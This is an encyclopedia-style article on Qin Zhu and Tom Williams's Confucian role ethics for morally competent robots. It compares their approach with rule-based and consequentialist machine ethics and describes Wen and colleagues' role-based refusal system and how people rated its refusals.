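# Qin Zhu and Tom Williams on Confucian role ethics for morally competent robots

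## Rule-based robot morality and the Confucian alternative

Machine ethics studies how artificial agents, such as robots, could judge, act and speak in line with human morality. Since 2018 the philosopher Qin Zhu and the roboticist Tom Williams, with several co-authors, have developed an approach that draws on Confucian role ethics. They hold that a social robot, one that works or lives among people and interacts with them, should reason and talk about right and wrong in terms of its roles towards particular people, such as friend, tutor or teammate. Most earlier work gave the robot general rules to obey or outcomes to weigh.

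Williams, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The Confucian Matador*, illustrate the difference with an example in which someone asks a robot to fetch an unattended wallet from a nearby desk. The robot should refuse, and it can explain its refusal by saying either that fetching the wallet "would be stealing, and stealing is wrong," or that the wallet belongs to its friend Sean and "a good friend would not do that." The first reason, which they trace to Kant's idea of moral laws that bind everyone in every situation, would hold for any wallet and any robot. The second depends on the robot's friendship with Sean, so if the wallet belonged to a stranger, the robot would need to appeal to some other relationship.

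Zhu and Williams both taught at the Colorado School of Mines when the work began, Zhu in the humanities and Williams in computer science. Ruchen Wen, the third regular author, was a doctoral student in computer science there. Zhu later moved to Virginia Tech. In *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, a 2018 workshop talk, Zhu, Williams and Jackson asked how a robot should answer an immoral request, and proposed that a robot teammate has a responsibility to care about the moral growth of the people it works with. A year later, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) sketched a general approach in *Confucian Robot Ethics*. The *Matador* paper turned the sketch into advice for robot designers. In *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021) then compared Confucian and Western accounts of roles using ethical pluralism, the view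 that moral values are irreducibly diverse and can still connect. By 2022 the group had a working program that reasoned from role-based norms. Wen's doctoral dissertation, *Context-sensitive representations, reasoning, and communication for morally and socially competent robots* (2023), presented computational work of this kind alongside studies of how robots affect people's norms.

### Norms that a robot can follow and explain

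Zhu and Williams challenge what they call the "rule-based" approach, meaning any design in which the moral quality of an action depends only on whether it agrees with a general principle. The term covers both deontology and consequentialism, which philosophers more often set against each other. Deontology judges an action right or wrong in itself, by rules that apply to everyone, while consequentialism judges it by its results. A consequentialist robot counts as rule-based because it applies the same principle, that it should produce the best outcome, in every case.

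Deontological designs have received most of the attention. In the 2021 paper, Zhu and colleagues say this is because there is psychological support for the idea that moral reasoning involves applying norms of prohibition, permission and obligation, and because programs can easily translate coded norms into spoken explanations.

Much of the psychological argument comes from Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, and Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University. Malle and Scheutz (2014), in *Moral Competence in Social Robots*, started from people and left the choice of a moral theory aside. They asked which capacities make a human being morally competent, and treated each as something a robot might need as well. They arrived at four:

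1. a system of norms, with the words and concepts for talking about them
2. moral cognition and affect, which covers judging a violation and responding to it emotionally
3. moral decision making and action
4. moral communication, such as explaining, justifying or criticising what someone did

The robot at the desk would need all of these. It would have to hold a norm against taking other people's property, recognise that the request breaches it, choose to refuse, and say why.

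The other three capacities draw on the first, so all four depend on what a norm is. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid an action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it too. Taking milk in coffee is a widespread preference rather than a norm, because nobody insists that others do the same. Queuing for the coffee is a norm, because people both do it and demand it of others. Malle and colleagues argue that no human community can exist without norms, so a robot that enters a community must behave in ways that conform to its norms.

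Norms in this sense are much more specific than a short list of commandments. In early research by the same group, people named the norms that applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms they named applied to only one scene. Malle and colleagues count as context not only the place but also the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role, for example as assistant or guest. Norms also differ in strength, so they propose giving each pairing of action and context a number, where 0 means prohibited, 0.5 permitted and 1 prescribed. A robot facing two conflicting norms could then work out which violation would be less serious.

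In *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* (2020), Malle reported four studies of whether English speakers grade norms this way. In the first, online participants ranked 23 terms of prohibition or 23 terms of prescription from weakest to strongest. An individual's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.76 on average for prohibitions and 0.60 for prescriptions. People placed "frowned upon" below "unacceptable", and "unacceptable" below "forbidden". When a second sample rated the terms on a ten-point scale, the average ratings correlated with the earlier ranks at 0.98. This is good evidence that English speakers share a scale of norm strength, but weaker evidence that they consult norms when they decide what to do, because the participants sorted words and did not judge any actions.

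In *Learning How to Behave*, Malle and Scheutz accept that no designer could write out the whole network of human norms in advance. They want robots to learn the norms of the place where they work. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, had already included flexible learning and continuous updating among the basic properties of the human norm system.

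The second attraction, ready explanation, is easiest to see in a worked example. Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, imagine a robot that goes shopping for someone who wants a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot can afford only one of them. It has a rule to leave the shop with as many of the objects as possible, and a stronger rule against shoplifting. The authors write both in a temporal logic, a formal language for what happens always, eventually or next. The rule against shoplifting is:

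⟨o⟩. G ¬(leave ∧ holding(o) ∧ ¬bought(o))

G stands for "always", and the line forbids the robot to leave while holding an object o that it has not bought. The ⟨o⟩ at the front makes each such object count as a separate violation. The program then searches for the course of action that violates the rules least. It can trade off rules of equal priority, but following a lower-priority rule never makes up for breaking a higher-priority one. So the robot buys the glasses and goes home without the watch.

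If the user then asks why the robot did not leave with everything, the program constructs the course of events in which it did, finds the rules this would have broken, and compares that course with the actual one. The robot answers that it could have left with everything, but this would have broken more important rules. If pressed, it adds that walking out with unpaid glasses is worse than walking out without the watch. A sequence of grammatical steps turns the formulas into English. In a test with human judges, the full method did better than simpler variants on intelligibility, users' understanding of the robot and their trust that it would obey norms. Within the fragment of the logic that Kasenberg and colleagues handle, the robot gives the reason on which it acted, but they doubt that every formula has a coherent English equivalent.

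### A robot that simulates outcomes

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, took the consequentialist approach. His robot contains a "consequence engine", an internal model of the robot and its surroundings. According to *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), the engine intercepts the robot's normal choice of action, simulates every available action and records the outcomes. It then scores each action by a weighted sum: how near the action brings the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot, whether it endangers a human, and how close it brings the robot to the humans. The robot performs the action with the highest score.

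In the experiments, other small robots stood in for humans, and the danger was a hole. When a "human" headed for the hole, the robot could break its ordinary rules to prevent the fall, which was the greater harm. Winfield (2014) also described trials with two "humans" to rescue. In one run, the robot dithered between them and saved neither.

Winfield made the case for this design in an essay on the robotics site Robohub, *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015). An engineer can build a robot that acts on consequences because a simulation can estimate them, but Winfield found it much harder to see how to build one that acts on duties or virtues. The shopping robot of 2019 is one way to do it for duties. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield consulted, added in the design's defence that any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so a robot that attends to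 them is attending to at least one kind of moral consideration. Winfield claimed little more for the robot and called it an "ethical zombie". It follows harm-minimising rules that its makers coded into it and cannot justify a decision afterwards.

It therefore lacks moral communication, the fourth of Malle and Scheutz's capacities. Later versions could speak. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), a paper on Winfield's storytelling robots, describes a robot that tries out an action in its internal model and then tells it aloud as a story, which a second robot can run in its own model. Such a story describes an action but falls short of giving a moral reason for it.

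Language models have since made rules easier to write. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) covers robot "constitutions", rules of safe behaviour in ordinary language that designers place at the start of a model's prompt. One machine-generated constitution raised measured alignment from 68.7% to 80.6%. Recent work also still draws on the psychology of norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) studies whether language models can use norms to work out which object a speaker means, and it relies on the account by Malle, Bello and Scheutz for its point that some norms must give way to stronger ones.

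### Persons and their roles in Confucian ethics

The shopping robot and Winfield's robot each apply a standard to their next action. Confucian writers were more interested in how a person becomes good over a lifetime, which they thought nobody could do alone.

Zhu and Williams follow a reading of this tradition that is due mainly to the philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont. Ames and Rosemont define human beings as "the sum of the roles we live in consonance with our fellows", a phrase that Zhu and colleagues quote in the 2021 paper. On this view, nobody exists as a separate individual before taking on roles. Ames even argues that "person" is a social term that would hardly fit the only human being in the world. A role describes a relationship and carries expectations about how to live it well. The 2019 paper by Zhu and colleagues uses the example of a father. Nobody is a father without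 a child, and a father learns the virtues of a good one from dealing with his daughter rather than from books, because she gives him the occasions to practise them.

Classical Confucianism has five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. (Williams and colleagues later proposed a different five for people and robots.) The first three are family relationships, the fourth is political, and friendship connects the two spheres. The family comes first because people learn in it what they later need elsewhere, and being a good son or daughter is the model for being a loyal minister. Mencius, the most influential early follower of Confucius, argued that the concern people develop in these close relationships can extend naturally to people they are less close to, such as fellow citizens and strangers.

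The chief virtue in this scheme is *ren*, translated as benevolence, goodness or humaneness. People express it through *li*, or ritual, which includes both ceremonies in honour of ancestors and everyday conduct such as a formal greeting. In the ceremonies, each participant has a definite place and can reflect on how well they have lived their roles. Performing a ritual correctly is not enough. Saying "please" has moral worth when the right attitude lies behind it, and a nurse who only knows how to follow rules is not yet a caring nurse. A person who feels benevolent must also show it in conduct that others can recognise. *Li* overlaps with what Malle and Scheutz call norms, since Zhu and colleagues describe it as social norms rooted in a historical tradition, but Confucians focus on how practising these norms affects the person.

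That process, self-cultivation, has three parts that a person repeats throughout life: observing how people treat one another, reflecting on whether that conduct was appropriate, and trying out the lesson in practice. Williams and colleagues describe the stages of progress as beginner, developing learner, *junzi* (the exemplary person) and finally sage. Mencius held that everyone has the same potential to become good, so a person's progress depends on effort. It also depends on other people. For example, a doctor becomes benevolent with her patients' participation. Ames calls the result "relational virtuosity", which people can achieve only together.

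### Other readings of Confucian ethics

The *Analects*, the main record of Confucius's sayings, is a collection of short conversations and stories without a systematic theory. Readers have to work out why Confucius judged a situation as he did, so they can disagree about what kind of ethics the book contains. Scholars have read it as deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics and care ethics as well as role ethics.

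Confucian ethics is often read as a form of virtue ethics, which puts a person's character before the rightness of single acts. The *junzi* looks much like the flourishing person of Aristotle's ethics. Care ethics, which comes from feminist philosophy, puts concern for others before autonomy and following norms. The philosopher Ann Pang-White finds the same priorities in *ren*: affectionate bonds matter morally, care has to fit the situation, and private and public life cannot be separated.

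As Williams and colleagues summarize it, Ames and Rosemont's role-based reading of Confucian ethics shares care ethics' emphasis on relationships over individual autonomy and virtue ethics' emphasis on self-cultivation over obedience to rules. It adds the claim that people are primarily bearers of roles.

Williams and colleagues give four reasons for choosing Confucian role ethics for robots. Robots will enter society in structured and often hierarchical positions, and a theory of roles suits such positions well. Recent Confucian scholarship has much to contribute on the duty to remonstrate, or to object when someone is about to do wrong. Confucian role ethics also gives more attention to moral growth and other people than to individual autonomy. Finally, researchers on human-robot interaction had worked mostly with Western theories and could learn from it. Only the first reason favours the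 role-based reading of Confucian ethics over other readings. Elsewhere in the paper, they add that it is less clear how a programmer could put virtue ethics or care ethics into computational form, though they allow that either might work for deciding what a robot should say.

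## The case for roles and for ethical pluralism

Zhu and Williams make their case for roles across several papers. Put together, it has four steps:

1. General rules cope badly with the varied and changing situations in which people deal with robots.
2. The Western theories behind those rules centre on the autonomous individual and neglect care for others.
3. Robots enter society in roles that their designers assign.
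4. A robot's morality should therefore rest on its roles, as a complement to rules.

Zhu and Williams give roles more weight in some papers than in others. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues wanted roboticists to consider role responsibilities alongside rules, and in 2021 they again called the role-based framework complementary. Williams and colleagues went further and made roles the "bedrock representation" for a robot's moral decisions, even if a utilitarian calculation or a set of duties determines which actions are benevolent.

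### Rules and changing contexts

The complaint about context comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who wrote that the usual theories struggle with the "constant flux, contextual variety, and increasingly opaque horizon" of emerging technologies. Zhu and colleagues apply this to robots but do not describe a rule-based robot that failed for this reason. The closest example is Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the short list of commands that govern the robots in his fiction. Williams and colleagues argue that decades of research have shown such lists to be ambiguous and computationally intractable. They expect the same problems if programmers code in the three Confucian laws that the philosopher JeeLoo Liu modelled on Asimov's, the first of which requires a robot to fulfil its assigned role. The objection therefore applies to short lists of universal principles from any tradition,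 but not to the norms that Malle and Scheutz have in mind, which are narrow, numerous and already sensitive to the agent's role.

Consequentialism is even less open to the charge. A utilitarian applies one principle everywhere, but applying it requires looking at the facts of each case, so she can condemn a lie in one situation and recommend one in another. Winfield's simulating robot also chose by the facts of the case. Consequentialism may be rule-based in Zhu and Williams's sense, but someone can apply a general principle and still attend to context.

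Two narrower complaints about consequentialist robots are fair. Such a robot has to predict outcomes, which gets harder as situations become less familiar. Its friendship with a wallet's owner also affects its decision only if the friendship changes the outcome, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks friendship creates obligations of its own.

### The autonomous individual

Williams and colleagues use "autonomous individualism" to mean an outlook that prizes individual liberty above all else and so "values selfishness over attentiveness to others' needs". They find it in deontology and other common Western theories. They also adopt Rosemont and Ames's claim, in *Confucian Role Ethics*, that this outlook has encouraged political movements such as libertarian capitalism, which use individual freedom to justify cutting back equality and social justice. They conclude that roboticists who value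 equality and care should base their designs on a philosophy that supports those ideals.

This is a weak argument against deontology. For Kant, autonomy means binding oneself to laws that one could will for everybody, and he counted helping others among our duties. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick appealed to Kant, but so did John Rawls, who wanted institutions to favour the worst off. Utilitarians fit the description even less well, because they count everyone's welfare equally and value liberty mainly for its effects. Williams and colleagues also offer no evidence that a robot with a norm against stealing makes the people around it more selfish.

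Individual autonomy also has a better political record than they allow. Charles Ess, a philosopher at the University of Oslo, introduced the journal issue that contained the 2021 paper by Zhu and colleagues. In that introduction, *2021 Summer Issue Special* (2021), he connects individualism with a tradition of conscientious objection that runs from Socrates and Martin Luther to the women's suffrage and civil rights movements. He wants a more relational view of persons but worries about losing the freedom and rational autonomy that such movements depended on.

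A more modest version of the premise is still defensible. In *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, Ames (2010) says that the Greeks asked what a human being is, and often answered with a ready-made, self-sufficient soul, whereas Confucians asked how a person becomes fully human. A designer who starts from the Confucian question will pay more attention to how a robot affects its users' relationships. But even here "Western" is too broad a label. Ess has found that Aristotle, like Confucius, thought of people as relational beings and traced the order of the community to the family. According to *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*, an essay on a Chinese philosophy blog, the modern revival of virtue ethics was a reaction against many features of deontology and consequentialism that Ames and Rosemont criticise. Someone who rejects individualism could therefore choose virtue ethics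 instead of role ethics.

### Roles that designers assign

The firmest premise is that robots come with roles. Zhu and colleagues point out that designers imagine a robot's relationship with its user while designing it, and that a healthcare robot is meant for patients from the start. They discuss a politeness feature for Amazon's assistant Alexa, which they say makes it respond only to people who speak politely. Whether this improves anyone's manners may depend on the speaker's relationship with Alexa, since a father who ignores his daughter's rude request may affect her differently than a stranger would.

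A role alone does not settle what a robot ought to do, however, because a company could give a robot the role of keeping lonely customers talking for as long as possible. Zhu and colleagues adopt a test proposed by the political philosopher Daniel A. Bell and his co-author Wang. Under this test, communities should encourage robots that help people live up to their own roles, for example as children, parents or doctors, and restrict robots that undermine those roles. A robot that kept its customers from their friends would fail. Because the test depends on human roles, it works only if we already know which of them are worth protecting.

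### Ess's pluralism

Zhu and Williams also look beyond the familiar theories because people all over the world use robots. In the 2019 paper, Zhu and colleagues quote the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's warning that a philosophy of robotics drawn only from the West "won't always apply to non-Western countries". But a robot built wholly on Confucian ethics might fit Western users just as badly. In 2021 they therefore used Ess's version of ethical pluralism to compare the two traditions.

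Ess wants to avoid both dogmatism and relativism in responding to cultural difference. Dogmatists, or monists, assume that one set of norms, usually their own, is right for everybody. Relativists deny that any norm holds beyond a particular person or people. Ess (2020), in *Interpretative Pros Hen Pluralism*, argues that relativists contradict themselves when they present tolerance as a norm for everyone while denying that such norms exist. They also have no grounds for objecting to a culture that practises slavery or conquest.

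Ess's alternative takes its name from Aristotle's phrase *pros hen*, "towards one". We call an apple healthy because it contributes to health, and an appetite healthy because it is a sign of health. The two meanings differ, but both depend on the idea of health. Similarly, two cultures can interpret or apply the same value differently without either interpretation reducing to the other. This requires less agreement than Rawls's "overlapping consensus", in which communities with different outlooks share some common ground. Ess requires only that their practices point towards the same value.

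Privacy is the main example. Liberal democracies treat individual privacy as good in itself and as a means to personal autonomy. In Confucian thought, privacy has mostly suggested shameful secrets kept from the community. Yet Ess finds that people in China and Thailand have valued privacy too, mainly for the family or group. Ess writes in *East–West Perspectives on Privacy, Ethical Pluralism and Global Information Ethics* that governments in Thailand, China and Hong Kong introduced data protection laws largely because online commerce needed them, while Western laws protect a right of individuals who take part in democratic government. Ess reads all of these views and laws as interpretations of one value.

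Calling the differences "irreducible" overstates how fixed they are, since Ess also reports that young people in Japan, Thailand and China increasingly insist on Western-style individual privacy. People can also know that two practices share a value without knowing which practice to follow. Suppose a teenager confides in a household robot and a parent asks what was said. The robot may answer if privacy belongs to the family, but should not if it belongs to the individual. Pluralism explains why two families could reasonably want different robots, but it does not help when members of the same family disagree.

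Wong has similarly objected that *pros hen* pluralism leaves too much room for interpretations that are hard to defend, that people could misuse it to justify clear evils, and that it cannot resolve conflicts. Ess replies that this pluralism depends on *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, a trainable skill of judgment that lets people correct their mistakes. He accepts that pluralism will not resolve every conflict and that one must sometimes take a stand close to monism. His own stand begins with human freedom as the ground of equality and rights, so the limits on acceptable difference come from a commitment outside the pluralism.

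### Western and Confucian role ethics

Zhu and colleagues trace Western role ethics to Epictetus, a Stoic philosopher of the first and second centuries. Epictetus held that everyone has one cosmic role, as a rational being, which takes priority over several local roles, such as sibling, guest or citizen. People discover their local roles from their abilities, relationships and choices, and from divine signs. They can then reason from the role to the right action, as when an engineer infers that she must promote the public's welfare.

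Among contemporary philosophers, the Kantian Christine Korsgaard agrees that people form their identities partly through roles, whether chosen, like engineer, or given, like child. But she ranks reason above roles, so she thinks people should take on only roles consistent with Kant's moral law and may renounce a role that brings their duties into conflict. Tim Dare objects to deriving the force of roles from some other moral theory and wants to treat roles as more basic. When he took his child to an emergency department, he knew nothing about the doctor who would come in, but he knew what to expect because he knew the norms of the doctor's role. Christine Swanton thinks virtues are more basic than roles, because a role is not necessarily a good one.

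Both traditions recognise family and professional roles and hold that roles carry expectations. Both also have critics who doubt that roles can be the foundation of ethics. Zhu and colleagues find three main differences between the traditions.

The largest difference concerns the source of role norms. Zhu and colleagues say that Western philosophers treat roles as something one can define and criticise by reasoning in advance, while Confucians think role norms take shape in particular dealings between people. Their description of Western philosophers fits Epictetus and Korsgaard but not Dare, who holds that the norms of a role like fatherhood come from a community's practices and attitudes. For robots, Zhu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches. If Tina buys a companion robot, it should arrive with some general obligations of a companion, then refine or even drop some of them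 as it learns how to be a good companion to her.

Dare and the Confucians also differ over how family roles relate to professional ones. Dare separates them, and argues that a professional role can permit what ordinary morality forbids, with lawyers as his main case. Confucians, who model public roles on family ones, see the two as continuous. Zhu and colleagues ask whether a robot could likewise carry its moral abilities over from a personal role to a professional one, but do not answer.

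Zhu and Williams contrast how Korsgaard and Bell handle conflicts between roles. Korsgaard lets people renounce a role, while Bell looks for moral standards outside the roles. The two differ less than this contrast suggests, because both settle the conflict by appealing to something more basic than roles.

The comparison complicates the charge that machine ethics is too Western, because the field has drawn on only a narrow part of Western philosophy as well as neglecting the rest of the world. Deontology and consequentialism dominate the field, but a designer who wanted a role-based robot could have found materials in Epictetus or Dare. The method of comparison is open to the same charge, since it comes from Plato and Aristotle. Ess points to similar ideas of harmony and resonance in Confucian, Daoist, Buddhist and Islamic thought, but in 2021 he accepted a criticism by Ayesha Gautam and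 Deepa Singh that his pluralism risks remaining "exclusively Western-centric". Gautam and Singh propose *samvād*, a structured form of dialogue from the Indian tradition, as an alternative. The charge is strongest when it concerns whose norms a robot learns. Malle's scale of norm strength, for example, came from English speakers, and another language community might grade its prohibitions differently.

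### Whether roles can guide action

Bell distinguishes a strong claim, that our roles determine the content of our moral obligations, from a weak claim, that they only limit what we ought to do. Ames holds the strong claim. Bell prefers the weak one because the obligations of a role change over time and because one person's roles can conflict. He thinks people should meet the obligations of their roles as long as doing so does not violate fundamental principles such as human rights. Ess calls the conflict between roles the "Antigone problem", after the heroine of Sophocles's play. As a sister, Antigone must bury her brother, but as a citizen she must obey the ruler who has forbidden the burial.

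Peimin Ni defends Ames and Rosemont by denying that they offer preset standards for abstract roles. One such standard is the "three obediences", which told women to obey first their father, then their husband and then their son. On Ni's reading, right and wrong emerge from particular interactions between the people who live the roles. Role ethics then doesn't have to defend the three obediences. But this reading gives a robot's designer little guidance, because the designer has to decide before any interaction takes place what the robot will attend to.

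It also doesn't answer Swanton's question about what makes a role, or a way of living it, good. In *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Angle argues that if role ethics told parents only to be like other parents, a society of bad parents would produce more of them. Likewise, a robot that learned to be a carer by copying whatever carers do would become a bad carer if the carers it copied were bad. Ames and Rosemont do better, because they praise conduct that is meaningful or that leads to harmony and growth. But Angle asks whether those standards come from roles. He imagines Stan, who bullies his family and cheats on his wife, but earns a good salary and considers himself a good father. If told that his family life lacks harmony, Stan can reply that he isn't interested in harmony and just wants to go on being a good father.

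A reader of Angle's essay answered that Stan is missing goods that only parenthood can offer. On this view, asking him for a more meaningful family life is like asking musicians to play with more energy, which brings out more of what the music already contains. This is a reasonable defence of Ames and Rosemont as a theory about people. It is less useful for robots, because they don't learn about the goods of parenthood by being parents, and someone would have to tell them what those goods are.

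Zhu and colleagues test their own theory on a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication. The robot's role includes improving the patient's wellbeing, which favours pressing the patient to take it, and respecting the patient's agency, which favours accepting the refusal. On Bell's strong claim, the role should determine the answer, but here it supports both. On the weak claim, the role at least rules out forcing the pill on the patient, hiding it in food or simply leaving. The robot could still try to persuade the patient, wait, call a nurse or let the matter drop. Ni would look at why this patient is refusing, whether it has happened before, and how the patient and robot usually get on. Those facts matter, but the robot still needs to know how much weight to give them. A principle from outside the role could settle it, for example that an adult who understands the consequences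 may refuse treatment.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the robot needs "some more fundamental moral principles" to help it in such dilemmas. They add that even a robot that evaluates whether an action is benevolent, rather than whether a norm forbids it, will depend on norms that encode a community's consensus about benevolence. This gives up the strong claim and leaves roles as a complement to rules.

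Relying on consensus also creates a difficulty, because consensus cannot fully replace a more fundamental principle. Earlier in the same paper, Zhu and Williams observe that most of a community may approve of a role that is not good. Many doctors once agreed that a good doctor should hide a fatal diagnosis from the patient, and a robot that followed their consensus would have lied.

### Roles that oppress

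Kathleen Higgins worries that Ames idealizes the family. She argues that strong demands to conform to roles can oppress sexual minorities "and others who perform their roles atypically". A robot could add to this pressure if it explains itself by what a good husband or a good mother would do. It would have to assume some picture of those roles, and a father who stays at home with his children may not fit it.

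Zhu and Williams share part of this worry. They replaced the five Confucian relationships for robots partly because some of them impose sexist hierarchies. Williams and colleagues suggest that a robot should still recognise a marriage, but as "spouse-spouse" instead of husband and wife, and that designers should reconsider which actions count as good within it. They keep other hierarchical relationships, such as supervisor and subordinate. One defence of this is that a robot in a subordinate role is not oppressed as a wife might be. But the judgment that a traditional role is sexist must rest on something other than the role itself.

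Williams returned to the problem in a workshop paper with Yifei Zhu (not the Qin Zhu of the earlier papers). Williams and Zhu (2026) say that Confucian role ethics avoids the troubled history of deontology but has strict patriarchal origins. They begin to consider how a feminist approach could avert the resulting problems, and present this as a first step towards a feminist robot ethics. The idea has a precedent in Pang-White's reading of Confucian ethics as care ethics.

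The admission also weakens the earlier argument about libertarian capitalism. Patriarchy counts against Confucian role ethics at least as much as libertarianism counts against deontology, if a theory's history counts against it at all. Williams and Yifei Zhu hope that a theory can outgrow its history, but deontologists can make the same defence. A feminist approach would, however, give designers a standard from outside the roles, which Bell and Swanton both ask for. Designers could use it to reject the role of the obedient wife even in a community that approves of it.

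## How a robot would reason and explain itself through roles

In 2020, Williams and colleagues described three ways designers can use Confucian ethics. They can build it into the robot's reasoning, with data structures and algorithms that represent roles. They can build it into the robot's speech, so that the robot gives reasons like "a good friend would not do that". Or they can use it to judge whether the robot's conduct helps people become better, regardless of how the robot reasons or what it says.

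Each of these can work without the others. A robot could reason with general norms and still explain itself in terms of friendship, if people turned out to respond better to that. Williams and colleagues accept that this would make the robot less transparent, because it would give a reason other than the one it acted on.

This concession is hard to reconcile with their attack on language models in the same paper. They complained that such models produce statistically likely text without regard for whether it is true, which is "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense and the "mechanical bull" of the paper's subtitle. Their example was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so the complaint predates the models that can now run a robot. But a robot that talks about friendship only because such talk works is also choosing its words for their effect.

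### Five relationships and Liu's principles

Of the five classical Confucian relationships, Williams and colleagues thought that only friendship clearly applied to robots. They proposed a new set:

- **owner and ownee**, such as an elderly person and their service robot
- **supervisor and subordinate**, such as an employee who gives a robot a cleaning task
- **adept and novice**, such as a robot tutor and a child
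- **teammate and teammate**, such as a robot and an astronaut doing maintenance together
- **friend and friend**, such as a robot companion and a child in hospital

Designers can add other relationships, and they have to decide who belongs in each one. An owner is usually a particular person, but a service robot in a public place may have to treat anyone it identifies as a customer as its supervisor. Relationships can also overlap. Someone who buys a companion robot is its owner and perhaps its friend, and may give the robot orders that it ought to question as a friend.

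JeeLoo Liu proposes three principles modelled on Asimov's laws. A robot must "first and foremost" fulfil its assigned role. When it has other options, it should not inflict on people what they would most dislike. It must help people who are trying to improve morally, unless this would violate the first two principles, and it must refuse to help with projects that would bring out people's evil qualities or produce immorality.

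Suppose a shop assigns a robot to sell as much as it can, and the manager tells it to mislead customers. The principle about roles seems to require the robot to obey, while the principle about immoral projects requires it to refuse. The exception for the robot's role covers helping people improve but does not clearly cover refusing to help them do wrong. A programmer would have to decide which principle takes priority and define "immorality" in terms a computer could apply. Williams and colleagues therefore reject such lists of principles as programs but accept them as guidelines for judging a robot's conduct. A designer can usefully ask whether a finished robot fulfils its role and encourages moral growth, even if neither appears in its code.

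Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, gives seven principles, including these three. Liu says that Confucian ethics is not a rule-governed theory and that turning it into rules takes a "liberal interpretation" of the *Analects*. The robot would also learn from experience, so Liu does not rely on the principles alone. One of the added principles tells the robot to be flexible and make the decision most appropriate to the situation, which is reasonable advice but gives a program no way to determine which decision that is.

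Liu's principles show how much can depend on a role. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Liu concludes that a robot should pull the lever if it is the trolley's driver or a railway worker, but not if it is a passer-by. Liu likewise concludes that a self-driving car should protect its driver, even if swerving into a tree would save a school bus. Many people would reject that conclusion, and pointing to the car's role would not persuade them, because they question whether cars should have that role.

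### From Jesse's request to a refusal

Wen, Han and Williams (2022), in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*, built what they describe as the first working system to put relational roles at the centre of a robot's moral reasoning. Its knowledge of relationships takes the form of a graph. Each point in the graph is a person or robot, including the robot itself, and each line between two points carries the roles that the pair hold towards each other. If a small humanoid robot called Nao teaches a student called Jesse, the line between them reads:

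Rel(Nao, Jesse, Teacher, Student)

The system stores facts about the situation separately, for example that Jesse is taking an exam. It also has a set of role norms, which all have the same form:

C ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Roleᵢ, Roleⱼ) ⇒ D Act(a, γ)

C stands for the conditions that make up the context, and Rel for the relationship between two agents, aᵢ and aⱼ. If both hold, the norm assigns a moral status, D, to one agent, a, taking a course of action, γ. The status can be O for obligatory, P for permissible or F for forbidden. The norm for exams is:

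taking_exam(aⱼ) ∧ Rel(aᵢ, aⱼ, Teacher, Student) ⇒ F Act(aᵢ, give_answer(aᵢ, aⱼ))

In words, a teacher must not give a student answers while the student is taking an exam.

Suppose Jesse asks Nao for the answer to question 7. The program looks for norms that forbid this kind of action and finds the one about exams. It substitutes Nao for aᵢ and Jesse for aⱼ, then checks whether its stored facts include the exam and the teaching relationship. They do, so the program returns the norm as one the action would violate. If it had found no such norm, it would have returned an empty set. The check considers only prohibitions, so a norm that obliged Nao to give the answer would not change the result.

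A set of sentence templates then turns the violated norm into one of four refusals:

- An **action explanation** says only that Nao cannot give the answer.
- A **contextual explanation** adds that Jesse is taking an exam and that Nao should not give answers during one.
- A **role explanation** adds instead that Jesse is Nao's student and "a good teacher should not give their student answers".
- A **contextual role explanation** mentions both the exam and the relationship.

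Here the robot's explanation comes from the norm that led it to refuse, so its reasoning and speech match, which the 2020 paper did not require. The match is only partial, because the role explanation leaves out the exam and so states a broader norm than the one Nao holds. Nao's norm would allow it to go through the answers with Jesse the next day.

### How people judged the refusals

Wen and colleagues tested the four refusals online with 120 participants. They filmed a robot in four roles, each with its own scene and request. Each participant watched four videos that together covered every role and every kind of explanation. After each video, participants rated how much they trusted the robot, how well they understood its decisions and how intelligent it seemed. The trust questionnaire covered reliability, capability, ethicality and sincerity separately.

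Overall, any reason did better than a bare refusal on every measure except sincerity, where only the explanation with both context and role had a clear advantage. The best kind of reason depended on the scene:

| Robot's role | Request it refused | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | Tell Riley, its supervisor, to take out the trash | Role reasons did better than context reasons |
| Teacher | Give a student an exam answer | Context reasons did better than role reasons |
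| Teammate | Fetch a toolbox that Sam, its teammate, is using | Both did equally well, and better than no reason |
| Friend | Keep a meeting secret from its friend Alex | Reasons helped only people's confidence that they understood the robot |

The researchers report these results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if an effect exists than if it does not. For trust in the subordinate robot's reliability, the factor favouring role over context explanations was about 206. For the teacher robot, the factor favouring context over role explanations was about 33. Both are strong evidence of a difference, but they do not measure its size.

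Wen and colleagues rejected the idea that people accept talk of roles from a robot that ranks below them and resent it from one that ranks above them, because participants had no problem with the teacher robot when it mentioned both its role and the exam. A simpler explanation is that each reason worked when it gave people the information they needed. In the office, when the robot explained itself by context, it said only that it was in the workplace, which is no reason not to pass on a message. The role explanation revealed that Riley was the robot's supervisor. In the exam room, the exam was the important fact.

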